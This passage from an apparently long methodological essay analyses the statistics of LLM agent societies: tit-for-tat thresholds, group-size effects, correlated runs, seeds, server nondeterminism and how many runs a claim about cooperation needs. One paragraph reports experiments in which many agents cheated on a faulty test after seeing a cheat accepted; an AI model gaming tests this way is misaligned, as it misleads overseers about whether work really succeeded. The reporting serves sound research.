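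Under the standard payoffs, two cooperators get 3 points each per round, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each and two defectors earn 10 each. When the two types meet, tit-for-tat earns 9 and the defector 14. Tit-for-tat therefore earns 1 point less than a defector would when paired with a defector, but 16 points more when paired with a tit-for-tat player.

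Tit-for-tat therefore succeeds only if its players meet each other often enough. In a very large population, selection spreads tit-for-tat if its share is above 1/17, or about 6%, and removes it if its share is below that. If the game lasts only four rounds, the threshold rises to 20%.

In a small population, chance can produce enough cooperators for selection to start favoring them. A lone tit-for-tat player among eleven defectors averages 9 points to their 10.4. If chance produces a second, the two average 10.9 points to the defectors' 10.7. When the game has a weight of 1% in determining fitness, a lone tit-for-tat player has a 9.8% chance of taking over the population, according to Nowak and colleagues' formula, compared with 8.3% for a neutral variant.

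For large populations and weak selection, they found that selection favours the takeover if the break-even share is below one third. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) describes this one-third rule as well established across a wide range of models, including some that replace a whole generation at once, but also discusses exceptions.

Cooperation starts most easily in populations of intermediate size. In a very small group, a player who helps a partner is helping a large share of its competitors. With the payoffs above and weak selection, selection favours tit-for-tat only if the game lasts more than 10.5 rounds in a group of three, or more than 3.75 in a group of twelve. In a very large population, selection against rare cooperators is too reliable for chance to overcome.

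Every Claude agent in the donor game gives something from the beginning, so no society starts with a lone cooperator. But the same reasoning could explain how early luck lasts. If generosity benefits an agent only when enough others reward it, a society slightly above the break-even point selects generous advisers, and one slightly below selects stingy ones.

### Population size and apparent disposition

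If such a threshold exists, the number of agents in a simulation affects how cooperative the model looks. The table uses an illustrative threshold of 48.5%, midway between the highest failed Claude run and the lowest successful one. The five first-generation rates average 49.6%, with a standard deviation of about 4.2 points. If rates follow a bell curve around that average and the agents are independent, larger societies start above the threshold more often, as the third column shows. The last column repeats the calculation for a model whose true average is 47.4%.

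| Agents | Standard deviation of the first-generation rate | Societies starting above 48.5%, average 49.6% | Societies starting above 48.5%, average 47.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4.2 points | 60% | 40% |
| 48 | 2.1 points | 70% | 30% |
| 1,200 | 0.4 points | over 99% | under 1% |

The model is the same in every row, yet it seems to cooperate somewhat more often than not with twelve agents and seems certain to cooperate with 1,200. The last column matters because five runs give only a rough estimate of the average, with a standard error of 1.9 points. Given these figures, a very large Claude society might cooperate nearly always or almost never.

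Real language models show this pattern in the naming game, in which agents meet in pairs, each picks a word, and the group settles on one. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, extracted word probabilities from four models and used them to simulate groups of many sizes. With one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o groups that settled on the favoured word rose from 63% to 100% as the groups grew. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. With another pair of words, single Llama agents preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other.

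Tanaka (2026), in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, found something similar with GPT-4o agents choosing between "Dog" and "Cat" as a label. Groups of eight varied from run to run, while groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat". Tanaka's explanation is that an agent undecided between two words can say only one, and the listener treats that word as evidence, becomes more likely to use it, and passes it on. In Tanaka's mathematical model, an evenly balanced group would stay balanced if agents could transmit their full probabilities, but saying a single word is enough to upset the balance.

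Neither study had generations or survivors, so they support the role of group size without showing that donor-game societies have a threshold.

### How final resources enlarge differences

A short derivation shows how strongly average final resources exaggerate differences in behaviour. Suppose every donor gives away a fraction *d* of what it holds. Before a round, each donor has *a* units and each recipient has *b*. The donor keeps (1 − *d*)*a*, and the recipient, whose gift doubles on the way, ends up with *b* + 2*da*. The roles then swap, so the new donors' and recipients' holdings are

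(*a*, *b*) → (*b* + 2*da*, (1 − *d*)*a*).

If *d* is one half and everyone starts with 10 units, then after one round the next donors hold 20 and the next recipients 5. After two rounds the figures are 25 and 10, and after three they are 35 and 12.5. Total wealth grows each round by *da*, the amount the donors give up.

After a few rounds, holdings grow by a nearly constant factor *g* per round. Substituting steady growth into the rule gives *g*² = 2*dg* + (1 − *d*), so *g* = *d* + √(*d*² − *d* + 1). The factor is 1 when nobody gives and 2 when everybody gives everything. It is 1.31 at *d* = 0.44 and 1.41 at *d* = 0.54, the lowest and highest first-generation rates among the five Claude runs. This difference compounds over twelve rounds, and the exact mean holdings at the end are about 238 and 554 units, compared with 30,720 at *d* = 1. The most generous first generation would finish more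 than twice as rich as the least generous, before any evolution has taken place.

This makes averages over runs treacherous. The table shows five invented societies whose donation rates are evenly spaced around 50%.

| Donation rate | Average final units | Share of the five-society total |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37 | 0.5% |
| 35% | 115 | 1.6% |
| 50% | 394 | 5.3% |
| 65% | 1,442 | 19.5% |
| 80% | 5,413 | 73.1% |

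The five societies average about 1,480 units, roughly what a single society giving 65% would reach. If the most generous one had given 50% instead, the average would fall to 476. A rising average can therefore come almost entirely from one run. Comparing donation rates, or the logarithm of final resources, avoids most of this problem.

The compounding has less effect on evolution because the program selects agents by rank. An agent that finishes ten times richer than a rival gets no more places in the next generation than if it had finished one unit richer.

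### What shrinks early differences

Several forces can shrink an early chance difference. The simplest to calculate is the effect of a model's default, the kind of strategy it tends to write regardless of what it has read. Suppose each newcomer's donation rate lies a fraction *r* of the way from the survivors' average to this default. Newcomers are half of the population, so each handover multiplies the gap between two societies by 1 − *r*/2. If *r* is 0.2, 39% of the original gap remains in the tenth generation, compared with only 8% if *r* is 0.5.

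Random mutation can have the same effect. If every strategy is either generous or stingy, and one in ten copies of each type switches to the other, *r* is again 0.2. Strategies written without any advice would also help to erase early differences, but the donor game has none after the first generation. If one newcomer in six ignored the advice, and nothing else widened or narrowed the gap, 46% of it would remain in the tenth generation.

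Models pull text towards defaults. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) passed 20 different starting texts along chains of 50 rewritings. Properties such as toxicity and length tended towards particular values, and the pull was stronger for toxicity. It was also stronger under open-ended instructions than under an instruction to rephrase. The donor-game prompt gives newcomers a good deal of freedom, since it tells them to modify the advice and create their own strategy. This suggests a fairly large *r*, although Perez and colleagues did not study strategies or donations.

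*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes a similar convergence in the statistical features of language. A measure of the difference between runs fell from 0.042 to 0.019 over ten generations. At the rate fitted for LLaMA-2, 95% of the convergence would take 17 generations, and filtering the text for quality roughly halved that rate. A researcher who stopped at generation ten would still see differences between runs, even though they were shrinking.

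In the arithmetic market, average accuracy rose from 38% to 67% even when Pilgrim and colleagues removed agents at random, apparently because rewriting tended to make instructions more elaborate. The rise was not statistically significant over ten runs after correction for multiple tests, so it is only suggestive evidence of a default in that market.

Selection can also make societies more alike when one type of strategy wins from almost any start. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who tended to imitate the AI assistants that earned more. When the assistants played in larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate.

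Whether an early majority lasts often depends on how a default compares with the pull of the crowd. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured both. They repeatedly showed agents the opinions of everyone else in the group and asked them to choose between two positions. Let *m* run from −1, when everyone holds the second opinion, to +1, when everyone holds the first. The probability that an agent chose the first was close to

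½(1 + tanh[β(*m* + *h*)]),

where β is the strength of conformity and *h* is the model's own bias towards the first opinion. The S-shaped function tanh keeps the result between 0 and 1.

Suppose β is 2. With a bias of 0.1, the disfavoured opinion can persist once about 60% of a large group supports it. A bias of 0.3 exceeds the critical value of about 0.27, so the opinion cannot persist however much support it starts with.

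In groups of 50, De Marzo and colleagues found that an early majority can last or disappear, depending on the model and the question. On one question about gender and sex classification, groups running Google's Gemma 3 27B always settled on the same position from an even start. When 70% began with the other position, some runs ended on each side, and when 90% did, virtually all runs stayed with it. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, the same model returned to renewables from every start. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B also returned to its default on the gender question.

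Vaid's experiments also included cases of damping. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. In the networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them. Handovers, the case most relevant to generations, also weakened the effect of seeing an accepted cheat. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen one cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not.

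Newcomers in the donor game also receive little information, just a sentence and a score from each survivor. But the sentence often contains exact numbers, which are easier to pass on than a habit, so more of an early difference may reach the next generation.

Claude's suggested mutation bias towards generosity could turn a small early gap into three successes and two failures only if the bias's size or direction depended on the advice newcomers read. Newcomers would have to be more generous than generous advisers, but not more generous than stingy ones. If they instead wrote more generous strategies by the same amount whatever they had read, every Claude society would become more generous, but the gap between them would not widen. If the bias pulled all newcomers towards one generous default, the gap would shrink. Vallinder and Hughes' proposed comparison against a fixed background population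 could test whether the bias depends on advice, if newcomers received generous advice in some trials and stingy advice in others.

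## What counts as an independent run

Five runs of the donor game produce 7,200 donation decisions and 330 written strategies, but only five final outcomes. Agents in the same run respond to one another's gifts and learn from one another's advice, so one lucky start can push all of them in the same direction. Each run is therefore one observation for a claim about how a model's societies end, however many agents and generations it contains.

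The unit of analysis is whatever counts as one observation. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises researchers to find the level at which an experiment independently randomizes its conditions. The tutorial's example is a network simulation that follows a million data packets in a single run. A student who sets the sample size at a million gets a tiny error bar but has observed one network a million times, a mistake called pseudoreplication. The simplest fix is to reduce each run to one number, such as its average donation rate in the tenth generation, and do the statistics on those numbers.

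The right unit of observation depends on the claim. Five runs supply 60 independent observations of what Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes when it first reads the rules, because first-generation agents write their strategies before interacting with other agents. Once play begins, agents in the same run are no longer independent of each other. By the sixth generation, for example, all six newcomers in a run are reading the same advice.

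Rates of rare behaviour are easy to misread when the events may all come from one run. In the version of the donor game with punishment, for example, Claude agents punished only about four times. If all of those punishments happened in one society, researchers could infer very little about how often a sixth society would punish.

### How correlation widens the error bar

Suppose each run has *m* agents, and let *r* be the correlation between agents in the same run. *r* equals the share of total variance that lies between runs. It is 0 if agents in the same run are no more alike than agents in different runs, and 1 if all agents in a run behave identically.

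If σ² is the total variance, a run's average has variance *r*σ² + (1 − *r*)σ²/*m*. The first part comes from differences between runs and the second from differences between agents within a run. Independent agents would give σ²/*m*. Dividing one by the other gives the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*r*,

which is the factor by which correlation inflates the variance of the average.

The table applies this to five runs of twelve agents, assuming donation rates across all the agents have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

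| Correlation within a run | Design effect | Number of independent agents that 60 are worth | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 60 | 2.6 points |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 29 | 3.7 points |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 6.6 points |
| 0.9 | 10.9 | 5.5 | 8.5 points |
| 1 | 12.0 | 5 | 8.9 points |

With a correlation of 0.5, a researcher who treats the 60 agents as independent reports a standard error of 2.6 points when it should be 6.6. The 95% confidence interval is off by even more, because the multiplier is 2.78 for five run averages but 2.00 for 60 agents. The researcher would report an interval of about 5 points either side of the average instead of about 18.

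In the later Claude generations the correlation was probably high, since some societies had become generous and others had not. Adding agents to each run would barely help. With a correlation of 0.5, increasing the agents per run from 12 to 1,000 lowers the standard error only from 6.6 to 6.3 points, as long as the larger societies differ from one another as much as the small ones did. If they differ less, as they might given the naming-game results, adding agents changes the society being studied as well as the precision of the measurement.

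### An experiment with cloned agents

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, compared interacting and non-interacting copies of one model. Each run had eight agents based on the open model Qwen3-122B, identical except for a private document. Half received a document that favoured one side of a budget question, and half received one that favoured the other. In the interaction condition, the agents then talked in pairs for 30 rounds, only with agents that had the same document. In the comparison condition, they read their documents and never talked.

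Every agent filled in a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to budgets, before and after each run. The researchers added up the absolute changes in each agent's five trait scores, then averaged this drift over the eight agents to get one number per run. Each of the two budget scenarios, a community grant called Greenfield and a workplace fund called Riverton, had eight runs with interaction and five without.

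In Greenfield, the average drift was 1.68 with interaction and 0.76 without. In Riverton, it was 1.63 with interaction and 0.71 without. The difference of about 0.92 in each scenario is modest, since it amounts to roughly 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale.

Zheng and colleagues used a permutation test on the difference. If interaction had no effect, the labels "interaction" and "no interaction" would be arbitrary, and there are 1,287 ways to assign them to thirteen runs so that eight get the first and five get the second. In Greenfield, all eight interacting runs drifted further than any of the other five, and no other assignment gives as large a difference, so the *p*-value is 1/1,287, or 0.0008. In Riverton, it is 0.0039.

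Analysing the same data agent by agent gave *p*-values below 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. The choice of unit did not change the conclusion here, but it did in a smaller follow-up. Zheng and colleagues switched off the agents' structured memory and compared three interacting runs with three that had neither documents nor conversations. For Greenfield, the agent-level *p*-value was 0.00000006, while the run-level permutation test gave 0.10, the lowest value it can give with three runs on each side. A *t*-test on the six run averages would give about 0.04, so the coarseness of the permutation test explains part of the gap, but counting agents still made a suggestive result look overwhelming.

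Zheng and colleagues conclude that each interacting population is one replicate, however many agents it contains. They point to the practice of computing confidence intervals over posts and comments from a single simulated society, a practice associated with the large social-media simulator OASIS. They recommend still averaging over posts and comments but computing the uncertainty over independent simulations.

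The advice is sound, but the measured correlations support it only weakly. In Greenfield the correlation in drift was −0.08 among agents that had talked and 0.13 among agents that had never met. In Riverton the corresponding figures were 0.03 and 0.04. The value of 0.13 gives the paper's largest reported design effect, 1.9, which would make 40 agents equivalent to 21 independent ones. But that value comes from agents that had never met, for which the true correlation should be close to zero. With five runs of eight agents, an estimate of a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.09, so all four figures are compatible with no correlation.

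The experiment therefore shows that 30 rounds of interaction change the agents, but not how alike it makes them. The agents' statements about the budget provide some more direct evidence of dependence. In Greenfield, word overlap was higher between members of the same group than between members of different groups, and this difference grew from 0.059 to 0.087 over the conversations. Donations in the donor game probably depend on one another more than questionnaire answers do, because most agents base their gifts on the gifts they have seen.

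In a control condition, agents had the same documents and the same number of model calls but spent the 30 rounds reasoning alone. Their drift averaged 1.45 in Greenfield and 1.43 in Riverton, about three-quarters of the shift in agents that conversed. The difference between social and solitary agents was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.14 and 0.39). Much of the change may come from a long history of generated text, regardless of which agent wrote it.

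The effect also varied by model. With GPT-4.1-mini, interaction raised drift by 0.11 in Greenfield and by almost nothing in Riverton. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, interaction raised drift by 1.6 in Greenfield and 1.3 in Riverton. The questionnaire was designed for people. The researchers gave it to the agents right after the conversations, so they don't know whether the drift lasts. The agents did not compete or replace one another.

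### Where chance enters a run

Runs can count as independent only with respect to the sources of randomness that each run samples anew. The donor game has several such sources, and the seed does not control all of them.

| Source of chance | What it affects | Does a new seed redraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pairing | Who meets whom, and in what order | Yes |
| Model sampling | Every word of reasoning and every donation | Only if the model accepts the seed; otherwise each run redraws it anyway |
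| First strategies | The twelve opening strategies | As for model sampling, unless the program loads saved strategies |
| Later mutations | The 54 strategies that newcomers write | As for model sampling |
| Server-side nondeterminism | Small shifts in the probabilities of words | No; it can change even when the seed stays the same |

Model sampling produces both the first strategies and the later mutations. Separating them is useful because an experimenter can save one set of founders, start many runs from it, and then estimate how much of the variance comes from the founders and how much from later chance.

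Researchers use "seed" to mean different things. In *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), each seed redraws the tasks, the distribution of facts among the agents and the structure of the network or game, while the model always picks its most likely word. Averages over those seeds cover different problems but almost none of the model's own randomness. Vallinder and Hughes use "random seeds" to vary the model's sampling while keeping the game the same. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) uses the term more conventionally, for 30 runs of a simulated technology forum with identical parameters and seeds numbered 42 to 71. It calculates confidence intervals across the runs and treats the variation between them as part of what a simulation study should describe.

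Server-side nondeterminism is the least familiar item in the table. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of model servers' unpredictability to this effect. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order of addition. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different word probabilities when the server is busy. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that the batch can also change between tokens within a single answer.

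Even without batching, identical requests can produce different outputs when the server reuses stored computation for the beginning of a prompt. The experiments in *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time, so no other request could interfere. Outputs still changed with this reuse on, and repeated exactly when the researchers turned it off. Reuse saves the most computation when many prompts begin with the same text, as in generational simulations where many agents' prompts start with the same rules.

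These small differences can matter. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time even at temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that, with sampling on, the shifts in probability are negligible for words that are almost certain or almost impossible, but significant for words with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. A choice between "40%" and "50%" in a strategy falls in that range. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes how rounding differences in the first few words can lead to different chains of reasoning.

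None of this makes two runs less independent, as long as other users' traffic is unrelated to the experiment, and ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.8 produces far more variation anyway. It does mean that nobody can replay a run.

Researchers who host an open model themselves can make its output repeatable. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a server mode that accepts a seed with each request and repeats its output even above temperature zero, with an average slowdown of 34%. Commercial services offer less control over sampling. OpenAI describes its seed setting as best-effort and does not guarantee determinism. A user on its forum reported in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that one of its interfaces had deprecated the setting and another lacked it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores even the temperature setting,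 according to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*.

Changes that affect many runs at once are a bigger threat to independence. If a provider updates a model halfway through an experiment, all the later runs share a change that the earlier ones lack. This may have happened to Zheng and colleagues, whose early DeepSeek runs with interaction used one model name while the matching runs without interaction used another. They had no record of the exact versions, so the comparison may partly be between two models. Krishnamachari recommends running the conditions in shuffled order to keep such changes from coinciding with a switch between conditions.

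### Five hundred repetitions of one library

Zúñiga Bolívar's study from May 2026 is hard to classify because it has far more runs than the donor-game experiment but, in one respect, only a single draw from each model. It follows a design from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* by Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), who asked language models to write strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. For each model and style of prompt, they collected 25 strategies per attitude, 75 in all, and had ChatGPT-4o turn them into code. They kept this library fixed so that they could check the code by hand before running it.

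A population of twelve players then evolves by a Moran process in which higher payoffs make a player more likely to reproduce. Each player has an attitude and, for each match, randomly draws one of the 25 strategies with that attitude. The process stops when all players have the same attitude. Willis and colleagues ran 100 of these processes per condition.

Zúñiga Bolívar applied the design to four newer models with three styles of prompt. The populations started balanced or mostly aggressive, and played with or without noise, which flips a tenth of all moves. This gave 48 conditions with 500 processes each, for a total of 24,000 runs.

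The extra repetitions removed an apparent anomaly. With 100 repetitions per condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the default prompt had seemed to reach cooperative endings more often when noise was added, unlike the other models. With 500, noise lowered its share of cooperative endings by six percentage points. At 100 repetitions, a share near one half has a standard error of 5 points, and the difference between two such shares has a standard error of 7. A true fall of six points would therefore look like a rise about one time in five, so at least one such anomaly was to be expected among the twelve combinations of model and prompt.

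But no language model takes part in these 500 repetitions. They only redraw which strategies meet, reproduce and are replaced, always from the same library. The result is a very precise estimate of how that library behaves. More repetitions do not enlarge the sample for a claim about the model that wrote the library, because that sample is the library itself.

Suppose the share of cooperative endings typically varies by 5 points between libraries by the same model. The standard error for a claim about the model is then 7.1 points with 100 repetitions of one library, 5.5 with 500, and still 5 with unlimited repetitions. Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges this problem and limits the study's verdicts to the libraries tested.

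A correction to the study gives some indication of how much a library can affect the results. In the first version, technical failures had left two Gemini 3.1 Pro libraries with 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75. When Zúñiga Bolívar generated full replacements, the most common ending in one balanced condition changed from neutral to cooperative. Two full libraries would probably differ less, since seven strategies are an extreme case. But no number of repetitions with the truncated library could have revealed the error.

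This limit also applies to the study's significance tests. From a balanced start without noise, 14% of populations using Gemini 3.1 Pro's default strategies ended aggressive, compared with 2% for GPT-5.4 Mini. The test statistic *z*, the difference divided by its standard error, was 7.2, and values above about 2 conventionally count as significant. If a new Gemini library typically moved that model's share by 5 points, *z* would fall to 2.3. Ordinary differences between libraries are unlikely to explain larger gaps. From a mostly aggressive start, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash with one prompt ended aggressive 65% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with another did so 12% of the time, a gap of 53 points.

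To estimate how much the library matters, a researcher can build new libraries by drawing 25 strategies at random, with replacement, from the existing 25 for each attitude, and rerun the Moran processes with each one. This bootstrap over strategies needs no further calls to a language model. It would not measure the effect of the prompt, which is also fixed within each condition. In the earlier study, changing the prompt style raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share of aggressive endings from 4% to 16%.

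The agents in Vallinder and Hughes' experiment write new strategies in every run, so the five Claude runs provide five samples of the model's behaviour, while 500 Moran runs provide one sample of 75 strategies. Which experiment provides more evidence depends on whether the claim is about the model or a particular set of strategies.

Zúñiga Bolívar also compared generations of Claude. Noise lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's share of cooperative endings by about 6 points on average, compared with 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the earlier study. The newer model's drop was 7 points smaller, but this gap is uncertain because each drop is a difference between two shares. For a single prompt, the standard error is about 7 points for the earlier drop, with 100 repetitions, and about 3 for the newer one, with 500. The gap therefore has a standard error of 7.8 points, so *z* is about 0.9 and *p* about 0.4.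 Averaging over three prompts should reduce the error somewhat, but *p* stays above 0.05 even on the most favourable assumption.

Zúñiga Bolívar decided against rerunning the old model because adding an experiment just to settle this result would break with a preregistered plan. Someone else could do much of the rerun without access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Willis and colleagues published its strategies. With 500 repetitions on both sides, the same cautious calculation would give a standard error of 4.5 points, and if the gap stayed at 7 points, *z* would be only 1.6. The noisy games also use their own strategy libraries, so each model's apparent sensitivity to noise partly reflects which strategies it happened to write for each setting.

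## How many runs a claim needs

If each run counts as one observation, the donor-game experiment has a sample of five per model. One success can show that Claude societies are able to become cooperative, but showing that they nearly always do takes dozens of runs. Showing that they do so somewhat more often than another model's societies can take a hundred runs per model.

These claims rest on counting successes, so researchers need to define success before they see the results. If a run counts as a success whenever the society ends more generous than it began, about half of all runs will succeed through drift alone. A stricter definition, such as a donation rate of at least 60% in the tenth generation, is harder to meet by chance.

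### "Cooperation can emerge"

One clear case is enough to support the claim that Claude 3.5 Sonnet societies can become more cooperative in this game with these prompts, and Vallinder and Hughes have good evidence for it. The plots of the Claude runs extend to thousands of units, while a society that gave 54% throughout, the highest first-generation rate among those runs, would end with about 550. Cooperation therefore grew, whatever the cause.

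Showing that cooperation cannot emerge is much harder. None of the five GPT-4o runs succeeded, but five failures in a row would still happen one time in twenty if 45% of GPT-4o societies succeeded. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, a researcher needs 14 runs if one society in five succeeds, 29 if one in ten does, and 59 if one in twenty does.

Vallinder and Hughes also conclude that their experiments falsify the claim that language models are "universally capable" of evolving human-like cooperation. Whether they do depends on what "capable" means. If a capable model has to succeed in every run, one failure refutes the claim, and at least seven runs failed. If it only has to succeed sometimes, GPT-4o's five failures don't refute the claim.

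### "Cooperation emerges more often than not"

Three successes in five runs is 60%, but a fair coin lands heads at least three times in five tosses exactly half the time. The result is very weak evidence that the true success rate is above 50%.

An exact confidence interval gives the range of true rates compatible with a result. If Claude succeeds in three of five runs, the 95% interval for its true success rate is 14.7% to 94.7%. At the lower rate, three or more successes in five would happen only 2.5% of the time, as would three or fewer at the upper rate. The table shows how the interval narrows with more runs if 60% of them still succeed.

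| Successes | 95% exact interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| 9 of 15 | 32% to 84% |
| 18 of 30 | 41% to 77% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% |
| 120 of 200 | 53% to 67% |

The second row shows 15 runs, the total Vallinder and Hughes would have if they counted the ten extra Claude runs in their supplement. Those runs would have improved the estimate considerably, but at this success rate, 15 runs are too few to show whether cooperation is the more common outcome.

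Researchers can work out the number of runs in advance with a power calculation. Power is the probability that a study detects a difference that really exists, and 80% is the usual target. Showing that a success rate is above one half takes fewer runs when the true rate is higher. For 80% power, a study needs about 200 runs if the true rate is 60%, 50 if it is 70%, and 20 if it is 80%.

### "Cooperation emerges reliably"

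Suppose "reliably" means that at most one run in ten fails. Ruling out a higher failure rate with 95% confidence takes 29 runs without a failure. If the true rate were exactly 10%, 28 runs would all succeed 5.2% of the time, and 29 runs would all succeed 4.7% of the time. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with the same confidence takes 59 runs without a failure.

A perfect record in a few runs is weak evidence of reliability. Using the same two-sided interval as before, five successes in five runs are consistent with a true success rate as low as 48%, and three in three with a rate as low as 29%. Three runs is not unusual. *SocioVerse2* (2026), a framework for simulating societies, used three runs for each language model and ten for the rule-based control in its comparisons on classic agent-based models. It ran some of its larger forecasting simulations only once, because repeating them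 would have exceeded a typical research budget.

Requiring zero failures also rejects many good models. A model that fails in only 5% of runs has a 23% chance of getting through 29 runs without a failure. A fairer test allows a few failures but requires more runs. One failure in 46 runs, or two in 61, rules out a failure rate above 10%, just as zero in 29 does.

Two failures in five Claude runs fall well short of supporting "reliably", but they don't quite refute it. If the true failure rate were 10%, five runs would still produce two or more failures about 8% of the time. If it were 5%, they would do so about 2% of the time. The result is therefore hard to reconcile with Claude being very reliable, but it is compatible with anything from Claude being fairly reliable to Claude usually failing.

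Vallinder and Hughes may have meant something weaker. The caption of their main plot describes "reliable cultural evolution of cooperation" for Claude, and "reliable" could mean only that the average clearly rises. The plot shows the average of the five runs with a shaded band of one standard error on either side. With so few runs, such a band covers the true average only about 63% of the time, even when the results follow a bell curve. A 95% band would be almost three times as wide. The average can also rise even if many individual runs fail.

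### "Model A's societies cooperate more often than model B's"

Claude succeeded in three of its five runs and GPT-4o in none of its five. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the models do not differ. In that case, the three successes are equally likely to fall on any three of the ten runs, which can be chosen in 120 ways. All three belong to Claude in 10 of these and to GPT-4o in another 10, so the two-sided *p*-value is 20/120, or about 0.17.

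With five runs per model, only extreme results reach the conventional significance level of 0.05. Four successes against none and five against one both barely reach it (*p* = 0.048). If ten runs of each model had produced six successes against none, the same proportions as three against none in five runs each, *p* would have been 0.011.

The next table gives the runs per model needed for 80% power, using the standard formula for comparing two proportions.

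| True success rates | Runs per model |
|---|---|
| 60% and 20% | 23 |
| 60% and 25% | 30 |
| 60% and 40% | 97 |

Fisher's test is more conservative than the formula and requires more runs, about 28 in the first case and 107 in the last. With five runs per model, a study would detect a true difference between success rates of 60% and 20% only 14% of the time.

The claim that Claude cooperates "especially" well when agents can punish each other is based on two sets of five Claude runs. Even if all five runs with punishment had succeeded, compared with three of the five without it, the *p*-value would be 0.44. Differences in run-to-run variance, such as the slight increase among GPT-4o runs with punishment, are even harder to establish. With five runs in each group, one variance has to be nearly ten times the other for the difference to be significant, even if the results follow a bell curve.

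A claim about two models also has to hold when the prompt is reworded, which repeating the same prompt cannot test. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a ten-round prisoner's dilemma 30 times per condition and treated each run as one observation. Presenting the same description of an agent in a different format, such as a table instead of prose, changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change moved another model's rate by one point. A hundred runs with one format would have given a precise estimate for that format without showing that the result depended on it.

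### What five runs can show

Five runs per group can be enough when a difference is large and appears in every run. If every run in one group scores higher than every run in the other, the two-sided permutation *p*-value is 2/252, or about 0.008, because only two of the 252 ways to assign ten runs to two groups of five put the five highest scores together.

The donor-game experiment contains at least one difference of this kind. The least generous first generation in the five Claude runs gave 44%, which would leave each agent with about 240 units if everyone gave that share. The plot of GPT-4o runs goes no higher than 40 units, so all five Claude societies almost certainly began ahead of all five GPT-4o societies. If Claude's two failed runs also finished above 40 units, every Claude society was still ahead in the tenth generation. Five runs per model are good evidence that Claude societies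 are richer than GPT-4o societies, but weak evidence about how often either kind succeeds.

GPT-4o's decline is also fairly well supported. If each run were equally likely to rise or fall, all five would fall one time in 32, which gives a one-sided sign-test *p*-value of 0.031. A one-sided test is appropriate only if the researchers predicted the decline beforehand. Otherwise the two-sided *p*-value of 0.0625 applies, because five rises would have been just as striking. Vallinder and Hughes make the stronger claim that GPT-4o agents "converge to mutual defection", but five declines are evidence only that cooperation tends to fall, not that it ends in mutual defection.

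According to the abstract, Claude's average scores are "significantly higher" than Gemini's, but this claim is less secure than the comparison with GPT-4o. If Claude's three successful runs finished above every Gemini run and its two failed runs finished below every one, a rank-based test would give a *p*-value of 0.69, even though Claude's average could be several times Gemini's. Gemini's crashes also make the comparison harder, because its success rate depends on whether researchers judge a run by its peak or final score.

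*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), a more recent cooperation study, contains both kinds of result. It gave five agents an energy budget that shrank with every token they wrote. Agents earned energy by answering questions, called "jobs", and could donate it to each other. Agents in some groups had instructions to maximise their own energy, and agents in other groups had instructions to maximise the group's total. Each condition had five runs.

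Agents told to cooperate attempted the same job as another agent an average of 8.6 times per run when they could discuss their plans, and 21.4 times when they could not. The standard deviations were only about 2.4, so five runs per condition were enough to detect the difference (*p* < 0.001 in a *t*-test). Competing agents who could discuss their plans averaged 12.8 such collisions, but the difference from cooperating agents has a *p*-value of about 0.08. One of the agents ran out of energy in two of the five cooperative runs and in none of the competitive ones, a difference with a *p*-value of 0.44. These calculations treat the runs as unpaired, although the conditions used the same five sets of jobs. Hansen and colleagues list the use of five seeds among the study's limitations and advise caution about small differences.

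### Formulas for means

Many researchers choose the number of runs with a formula for comparing two averages. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs and Δ the difference they want to detect. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of runs per group is roughly

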